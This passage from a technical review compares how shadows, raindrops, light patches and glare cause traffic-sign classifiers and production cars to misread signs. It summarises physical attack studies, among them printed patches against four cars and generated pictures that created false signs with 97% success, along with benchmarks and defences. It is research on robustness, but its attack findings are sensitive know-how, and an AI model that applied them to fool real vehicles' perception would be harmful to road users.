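Researchers therefore cannot use the average error rate over a set of cropped images to tell how well voting across frames would work. They need the error rate for each time a car approaches a sign, which few of the studies report. MohajerAnsari and colleagues reported it for their digital test on 30-frame sequences, where the right label would have lost the vote in about two thirds of cases.

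The spacing of the frames also matters. At 30 frames per second, 11 consecutive frames last about a third of a second, and a car at 30 mph moves five metres in that time. So a drop would blur almost the same part of the sign in every frame. Spreading the 11 frames over the whole approach would help against drops and against reflections that shift as the car moves, but not against a shadow.

### Patches on four production cars

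*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test of commercial systems. The team borrowed or rented four of these five cars: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 (all 2023) and Hyundai Tucson (2024). Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the team did not reveal which model it left out or which result belongs to which car.

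The attacks were printed patches meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the cars. The team had no access to the cars' software, so it used three published methods to design patches against two public detectors, hoping the patches would also fool the cars. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, including one that could read both. The team tested six patches on each of these five pairs of car and sign, for a total of 30 combinations. It drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

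Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patches tested on detectors other than the one they were designed for. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, and both patches worked in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed in every run.

Three runs are too few to rule out occasional successes, since a patch that worked half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The low speed also helped the cars, because at 5 mph they had six times as long to detect the sign as they would have had at 30 mph. The team's estimate that its results cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous, because it counts all sales of five brands although the team tested only one model each from four of them.

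### A car that remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues also found a likely reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars responded in every trial as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds, so these cars apparently store the sign together with its position and clear it only after passing that position.

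Such a memory makes a sign much harder to hide, because one successful detection at any point defeats the attack. It makes a false sign much easier to create, because one false detection is enough. The team divided the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If f_j is the attack's success rate in stretch j, then

hiding success = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m,

false-sign success = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

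With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, an attack that hides a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time, and one that creates a false sign succeeds 96.9% of the time. When the team applied the formula for hiding to a published patch that hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames, they got a success rate of 6.6%. The formula multiplies the rates as if the stretches were independent. If one cause, such as a fixed shadow, affects every stretch, the real success rate may be much higher.

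Shadows and light patches usually change a label rather than hide a sign. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but pointed out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one:

| Rule for speed limit signs | Reading that counts | Shadow that fools the classifier at every distance | Drop that covers the sign only at long range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first reading | The most distant | Wrong limit | Wrong limit |
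| Replace it with the latest | The nearest | Wrong limit | Correct limit |

A light patch from a fixed window would behave like the shadow, as long as the sun did not move it noticeably during the approach. A reflection of the car's own headlights changes with distance, so its effect would depend on which reading the car keeps. Keeping the latest one seems safer for speed limits, because the sign is largest and clearest just before the car passes it. The three cars that could read speed limits displayed the limit only once they were halfway past the sign, so waiting for the last reading would not have delayed the display.

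### Pictures that cars mistake for signs

A more recent test had a much higher success rate. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create pictures that a recognition system identifies as a road sign but most people do not. Their method, DiffSign, produces pictures that resemble street art or advertising. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% of those shown the pictures took them for real signs.

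The team tested DiffSign on commercial systems from two leading car brands on a sunny afternoon. They placed the pictures in front of the car or off to one side, and drove past ten times in each arrangement. An attack succeeded if the car's display showed the intended sign, a 5 km/h speed limit or, on another car, a warning of children crossing. The success rate was 97%. After each run the team moved the car away and made sure it had cleared its memory, so that one success could not carry over to the next run.

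DiffSign creates a sign, while the patches on the four cars had to hide one, and creating a sign is far easier when the system keeps detected signs in memory. The two teams also used different cars and patterns, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% does not mean that commercial systems have become easier to fool. An older study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. Altering an existing sign is closer to what a shadow does.

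All three studies used printed patterns, so their success rates do not apply to shadows, drops or light patches. The Translucent Patch, a sticker for the camera lens, is more like a raindrop, though a film is only a rough substitute for water. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) mentions a test of the patch on a Tesla Model X.

It remains to be checked whether anyone has tested a production car's sign recognition with a shadow, water drops or a light patch, and whether current test rules require cars to read signs in rain or against a low sun. The obvious places to look for such a requirement are the European Union's rules on speed assistance and the protocols of Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme.

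The rooftop test would be easy to adapt to shadows. A team could drive each car past the same sign with no shadow, with a shadow in a position chosen by a search, and with shadows in random positions. The car's display would show the combined effect of detection, tracking, voting and memory, even though the software is secret.

### Maps, other sensors and the planner

A map could catch some errors that survive all these steps, because a shadow or raindrop does not alter the stored speed limit. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that most carmakers combine maps with cameras. The websites and manuals of 12 of the 13 leading US brands with sign recognition mention only the camera. A map can also be out of date, as the voting scheme with old Street View photographs showed, so the car still needs a rule for which source to trust.

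Other sensors help in some cases. A second camera looks through a different part of the windscreen, so a single drop is unlikely to cover the sign in both views. But it would see the same shadow and light patch, and a low sun could dazzle both cameras. Radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser light, can confirm that an object stands beside the road, but radar cannot read the number on it, and a car's lidar seldom has the resolution to.

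If an error reaches the planner, its effect depends on which label the car receives. In simulation, Ma and colleagues found that a DiffSign picture made a car stop needlessly in all ten runs, while earlier attacks never did. They attributed the difference to detection range. The detector recognised their picture from as far as 30 metres away, but recognised an earlier pattern only from about 15 metres, which was too late to affect the car's decision. A misread speed limit does not have to be detected as early, because the limit applies from the sign onwards. The planner may still keep the speed down because of a bend or the car in front, and if the car only displays the limit, the driver can ignore it.

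*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that designers have to allow for such failures anyway. Stop signs blow over, some junctions lack one they should have, and an attacker could put a bag over the sign. A car that can handle a missing stop sign would also be safe if glare or a raindrop hid the sign completely. The argument is weaker for a misread speed limit. When a sign is missing, the car can keep to the previous limit or slow down, but if a shadow makes the classifier read 30 as 80, the car gets a plausible instruction and no indication that anything is wrong.

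## The three disturbances compared, and why they change the label

Shadows, drops and light patches can all make a classifier mislabel a sign, but they act at different points between the sign and the sensor and last for different lengths of time. The table compares them with camera glare.

| | Shadow | Drop on the glass | Light patch | Camera glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | On the sign | On the lens or windscreen | On the sign | Inside the lens or windscreen |
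| Effect on pixels | Lowers lightness, hardly changes colour | Blurs detail and mixes in light from elsewhere | Brightens, makes colours paler, can saturate | Lowers contrast, saturates the area near the sun, adds ghosts |
| Numbers a search controls | Six for a triangle | About two per drop | Three for a circle | No search on sunlight yet |
| How long it lasts | Whole approach of one car; a harmful position lasts seconds to minutes | Until a wiper, the wind or its own weight moves it | Whole approach of one car; a harmful reflection from a window probably lasts minutes at most | Veil: up to the whole approach; ghost: a few frames |
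| What it affects | One sign, for every car | Every sign that passes behind it, for one car | One sign, for every car | Every sign near the sun in the picture, for cars facing the sun |
| Physical tests on sign classifiers | Five signs, misread in 95–100% of frames | 59% and 54% of images misread in at least one frame | Four signs, all misread by day and at night | None with sunlight; a projector worked at dusk and at night but not at noon |
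| How often it occurs unaided | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | With a sign in view, about 0.75% of one 40-hour recording |

The last row has the weakest evidence, because only the Florida glare dataset gives even a rough frequency, and it comes from one sunny region. Ordinary shadows are certainly not rare, and *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) shows examples from LISA and from a German detection dataset. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* compares physical attacks partly by how often the disturbance occurs, and rates natural damage to signs as far more prevalent than laser or shadow attacks. Because that comparison is with attacks, it does not show that rust and fading are more common than the shadows of trees.

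The more values a search controls, the more arrangements it can choose from. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a circle of fixed radius has 1,024 possible centres, and a triangle has about 178 million possible sets of corners. Ten identical drops have about 3 × 10²³ possible arrangements, though each small drop changes only a few pixels. Having more arrangements gives an attacker more chances of finding a harmful one, but it also makes the search harder.

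### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The published success rates are less comparable than they look. They are all percentages of misread images, but the researchers obtained them in different ways. The next table shows the methods behind five of the rates, all for classifiers trained on German signs.

| Disturbance | Success rate | Classifier | Images | Search effort | What counts as success |
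|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shadow | 90.5% | GTSRB-CNN | Signs with an average L of at least 120 | Up to five swarm runs | Wrong label on the image |
| Simulated white circle | 65.1% | GTSRB-CNN | Images with an average L above 60 | 120 queries | Wrong label on the image |
| Simulated coloured hexagon | 100% | GTSRB-CNN | 200 stop signs | Up to 500,000 queries | Wrong label on the image |
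| Simulated drops | 66.6% | ResNet-18 | GTSRB images | 25 starts with up to ten gradient steps each | Wrong label on the image |
| Real drops | 59% | ResNet-18 | GTSRB images on a screen | Five seconds of video | Wrong label in at least one frame |

Three of the rows use GTSRB-CNN, and the order of their success rates may simply reflect their search budgets. The white circle had the smallest budget and the lowest rate, while the coloured hexagon had by far the largest budget and the highest rate.

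The studies also tested different versions of GTSRB-CNN, because each team used its own trained copy. Zhong and colleagues reported 99.0% accuracy on clean images, while the copy that Hsiao and colleagues attacked classified 91.5% of their bright images correctly. The two teams also selected images by different lightness limits. If both used the 8-bit scale, the light study included much darker signs, and its night results suggest that darker signs are easier to attack with light.

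*AdvRain* is even harder to place in such a table. It reports a fall in accuracy, and it requires one pattern of drops to work on every image of a class, which is more difficult than finding a new pattern for each image. The paper does try to compare *AdvRain* fairly with the earlier *fakeWeather* attack, by matching the two on structural similarity to the original image. *AdvRain* then lowered VGG-19's accuracy by 61% and ResNet-34's by 57%, while *fakeWeather* lowered them by 37% and 40%.

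Matching disturbances by image similarity works less well when they are of different kinds. A faint blur over a digit may barely change the picture as a whole but make the sign unreadable, while a dark shadow may change many pixels but leave the digit clear. How often people misread the disturbed signs would be a better common scale, but none of these attack studies used it to set the strength of the disturbance.

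### Three disturbances on the same classifiers

Testing several disturbances on the same classifiers removes many of these differences. Khan and colleagues did this in a paper for a 2025 workshop on safe artificial intelligence. They digitally added shadows, small light patches and simulated obstructions to signs from two datasets, GTSRB and PTSD. They attacked both specialised sign classifiers and general-purpose convolutional networks, and reported high success rates.

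Networks with spatial transformers resisted changes in illumination, which is a little surprising because a spatial transformer does not correct brightness. It may help by enlarging the symbol and cropping out some of the disturbance. These networks may also differ from the others in size or in how they prepare the image, which could explain the resistance. Removing the spatial transformer from one network and retraining it would show whether the spatial transformer is responsible.

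Khan and colleagues also tried adding targeted training data and using countermeasures based on feature importance, or how much each feature contributes to the decision. The study does not compare shadows and light with raindrops, since its obstructions hide part of the sign, whereas a drop blurs it.

Whether shadows or light patches cause more errors can depend on the signs, even with the same classifiers. In the tests of LAMDA, the training method that uses descriptions of signs, all four undefended networks misread more signs with shadows than with light patches on GTSRB, and the reverse on LISA.

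### Average error and worst-case error

An attack success rate measures something different from the risk on an ordinary drive. Let V be the position of a disturbance, S(x, V) the disturbed image, and y the correct label. Write 1{…} for a quantity that is 1 when the classifier f is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

average error = E_x E_V [ 1{f(S(x, V)) ≠ y} ],

worst-case error = E_x [ max_V 1{f(S(x, V)) ≠ y} ].

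The average error uses positions drawn as they occur outdoors. The worst-case error counts a sign as misread if any permitted position fools the classifier. It can never be lower than the average error, but neither figure determines the other, as two invented classifiers show:

| Invented classifier | Harmful positions of a light circle | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 1,024 on every sign | 1% | 100% |
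| B | All 1,024 on 5% of signs, none on the rest | 5% | 5% |

An attack study would rate classifier B as far more robust. But on a road with randomly placed light patches and no attacker, classifier A would make only a fifth as many errors as classifier B. *AdvRain* found a similar gap between raindrops placed at random and raindrops placed by a search.

Published success rates also tend to understate the worst case, because a search can miss harmful positions. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of random starts for their simulated drops from 25 to 35, the success rate on general photographs rose from 63.4% to 67.1%. If every start had the same chance of success on every image, the rate would have risen to about 76%. The smaller increase suggests that the search had already fooled most of the vulnerable images and that the rest were much more resistant. More starts would probably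 have found only a few more errors.

### Ordinary conditions in CURE-TSR

A benchmark that degrades images without searching for errors comes closer to measuring average error. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built one called *CURE-TSR* (Challenging Unreal and Real Environments for Traffic Sign Recognition). It has about 2.2 million images of 14 sign types, taken from Belgian road video and scenes made with a game engine. The team used video-effects software to add 12 conditions, including shadow, rain, a dirty lens and overexposure, each at five levels of severity.

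They trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 real images without added effects. One was a small convolutional network, and the others used older methods based on brightness, colour or edge directions. The test set had 3,334 images for each condition and level, or 200,040 in total. The table gives the conditions closest to those in this comparison. Its last column is from a later experiment, in which they added images from the game engine to the training data.

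| Condition | Effect on accuracy as severity rises | Average change after adding game-engine images |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Slight fall | +2.4% |
| Darkening | Falls by a few percent at most | +2.1% |
| Dirty lens | Uneven, because new dirt may miss the sign | +2.3% |
| Rain | For most methods, steepest fall at the mildest level | +2.8% |
| Lens blur | Falls by at least 27% for every method | +3.0% |
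| Overexposure | Falls by at least 27% for every method | +0.8% |

Shadows are among the mildest conditions in *CURE-TSR*, yet a search could find a harmful shadow for more than 90% of the signs in both attack datasets. This contrast is consistent with the difference between average and worst-case error, but it does not measure that difference, because the *CURE-TSR* shadows are vertical stripes across the whole picture and the classifiers differ.

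Darkening has so little effect because Temel and colleagues normalised every image first. If a program divides an image x by its overall magnitude ‖x‖, an evenly darkened copy kx gives

kx / ‖kx‖ = x / ‖x‖,

so the darkening disappears. A shadow over part of the sign does not cancel in this way, because k applies to some pixels and not to others.

*CURE-TSR* cannot fully replace measurements on the road. Its creators chose the severity levels, and an average over the five levels does not account for how often each occurs. Its rain is particles throughout the scene, not drops on the glass. The dirty lens condition is a closer match for drops, and overexposure is the closest to glare, although it lacks the ghost images that a real lens produces.

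*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the test with five training runs for each method. In the heaviest rain, a small convolutional network trained on clean images labelled only 57.9% of signs correctly. Its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was above 30 percentage points. If the network was too confident throughout, its average confidence was close to 90%, so a car that ignored low-confidence labels would still have accepted many wrong ones.

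### Are the conditions missing from the training data?

The classifiers may make these errors because they have seen too few shadows, drops and light patches in training. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the general point that high accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee robust recognition on real roads. Retraining with disturbed images added made the shadow, drop and light attacks all less successful, which also supports this explanation.

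The results in *CURE-TSR* are more mixed. Temel and colleagues added 3,080 degraded images to the training set, made from the 20 largest training pictures of each type of sign. This added examples of 11 of the conditions but no new source pictures, and average accuracy fell by 0.45%. When the team instead used 3,080 degraded images from the game engine, with many more source pictures, accuracy improved in 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and condition.

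The convolutional network's accuracy in haze rose by 3.5%, even though the added images included no haze. Its accuracy in rain, which the images did include, rose by only 0.7%. Temel and colleagues pointed out that haze resembles blur and overexposure, which were among the added conditions. New viewpoints and lighting may also have helped, so a general lack of variety could matter as much as the absence of a particular kind of weather.

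Varied training images alone are not enough to protect a classifier from heavy rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested AugMix, which mixes several hand-designed alterations of each training image. In the heaviest rain, the network trained with AugMix was 29.7% accurate, about half the accuracy of the network trained on clean images. Training against small pixel changes gave 54.0%, slightly below the network trained on clean images.

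The team had more success with a neural network that generates realistic rain. The simplest version of the training, which corresponds to average error, adds one random example of rain to each training image. The strongest, which corresponds to worst-case error, follows the classifier's gradients for ten steps to find more harmful rain.

| Training images | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
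| Clean only | 57.9% |
| Plus random rain at level 5 | 59.2% |
| Plus searched rain at level 5 | 62.8% |
| Plus random rain at level 2 | 66.1% |
| Plus searched rain at level 2 | 70.2% |

In the heaviest rain, training on milder rain worked better than training on the heaviest rain, which suggests that missing examples are not the whole explanation. Very heavy rain may hide so much of a sign that the classifier learns little from the picture, or the generator may imitate it poorly. Even the best method removed only about 29% of the errors. At level 2, searched rain probably did have an advantage over random rain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 7.2 percentage points.

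Shadows seem easier to learn from than rain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes classifiers trained on *CURE-TSR* images with no shadows or only the mildest ones, then tested on darker shadows. Adding generated variations to the training data had a larger effect for shadows than for rain. This would make sense if darker shadows mostly exaggerate the pattern in lighter ones, while heavier rain hides new parts of the sign.

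It is unclear how many of the remaining errors in rain a better classifier could avoid. *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation* (2026) reports 92.6% accuracy on *CURE-TSR* rain after processing the images, which suggests that most signs remain readable. But the method also discards poor-quality images, so this accuracy may apply to an easier set of images.

The night results also make this explanation harder to accept. LISA contains many night pictures, yet the light attack fooled one of the two LISA classifiers on nearly every dark image. Training a classifier on examples of a condition evidently does not protect it against an attack that searches within that condition for a variation that fools it.

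### Is attention drawn away from the symbol?

Liu and colleagues argued that raindrops change the label more by disturbing the classifier's attention than by reducing image quality. They based this on class activation maps, which changed substantially when they added drops, even though the drops covered few pixels.

The maps are weaker evidence than they appear, because of how programs calculate them. In the standard method, the map for class c is

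M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_{c,k} · A_k(i, j),

where A_k(i, j) is the response of filter k at position (i, j) in the network's last convolutional layer, and w_{c,k} is the weight of that filter for class c. The network's score for the class is the average of M_c over all positions, plus a constant. If a drop lowers the score of the correct class, the map for that class must therefore change too. A changed map describes the error in more detail, but it cannot show that a shift of attention came first and caused the error.

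The study of shadows on image sequences by MohajerAnsari and colleagues is a better test because its attention map came from a separate network, so the map was not just another form of the attacked classifier's score. Their shadows succeeded more often when the attack also aimed to disturb this map.

This is evidence that disturbing attention helps an attacker, but the gain could have other causes. The attention term may guide the search through areas where the classifier's score hardly changes. It may also favour larger or darker shadows, which do more damage anyway. Comparing shadows of equal size and darkness, with and without the attention term, would rule out the second possibility.

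The placement results for drops do not show why a drop in an influential region changes the label. The drop may draw the classifier's attention elsewhere, or it may just blur the part of the object that the classifier needs. To distinguish these effects, researchers could sort successful disturbances by whether they touch the symbol. A light patch confined to the rim of a speed limit sign leaves the number intact, so missing detail in the digits could not explain an error there. None of the main attack studies reports its results this way.

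### How much do small crops matter?

The last explanation is that cropped signs contain very little detail. *CURE-TSR* includes signs as small as 3 by 7 pixels, and enlarging one to 32 by 32 adds no information. Even in a sharp 32 by 32 picture of a speed limit sign, closing the two gaps in a 3 to make an 8 might change only about 15 of the 1,024 pixels.

In the earlier example of a pale sign with black digits, a shadow with k = 0.43 creates a lightness step of 114 at its edge, compared with 160 at the edge of a digit. A classifier that relies on local contrast could therefore mistake part of a shadow's edge for part of a digit.

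The physical shadow tests fit this account fairly well. For four of the five filmed signs, the classifier's most common label was another speed limit, 5 or 10 mph from the correct one. The fifth, a 45 mph sign, was mistaken for a warning of a traffic signal ahead. In the United States, that warning is normally a yellow diamond and a speed limit sign is normally a white rectangle, so a few changed pixels in a digit cannot explain this error.

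Raindrops fit this pattern less well. Liu and colleagues show five misread Chinese signs, and only the ban on pedestrians and bicycles received a closely related label. The classifier labelled a "slow down" sign as road works, for example, and a sign for a non-motorised lane as "no left turn". Five selected examples are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but the teams could use their existing results to produce a full table of which signs the classifier confused.

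Attacks can also have a high success rate on larger images. The simulated drops fooled ResNet-50 on 64.5% of general photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, not far below the rates for the two sign datasets. The photographs have many more possible labels, some very similar, which could offset the advantage of greater detail. *CURE-TSR* puts all speed limits in one class, so confusing 30 with 80 would not count as an error, but its heaviest rain still caused the clean-trained network to misread 42% of signs.

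To measure the effect of resolution directly, researchers could run the same attack on large photographs of signs and on copies reduced to 128, 64 and 32 pixels. If resemblance between signs matters most, designers could also change the signs, as *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) does to counter patches.

### Lightness, detail and colour

The three explanations probably apply to different degrees for each disturbance, because a shadow, a drop and a light patch damage different information.

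A shadow preserves most of the information in an image. It reduces the lightness of neighbouring pixels by the same factor, so software that knew the shadow's outline and darkness could largely reverse it. Errors under moderate shadows therefore show how much a classifier relies on lightness itself instead of the shapes formed by differences in lightness. The success of edge maps in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* supports this, although the additional training images may explain part of that success.

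Raindrops blur fine detail, so they test how much a classifier relies on it. The geometry of a windscreen suggests that one drop would often blur the whole of a distant sign. If so, the drop does not need to be carefully placed, and average and worst-case error may be much closer together for drops than for shadows. The large falls in accuracy under blur in *CURE-TSR*, which occurred without any search for the worst case, also suggest this.

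Light patches test how a classifier handles both colour and contrast. Gloss shifts the sign's colours, while saturation erases differences that no later processing can restore. That loss may be why the game-engine images improved accuracy under overexposure by only 0.8%. But a small patch saturates only part of a sign, so a classifier can still learn to use the rest. Retraining against light patches was far more successful.
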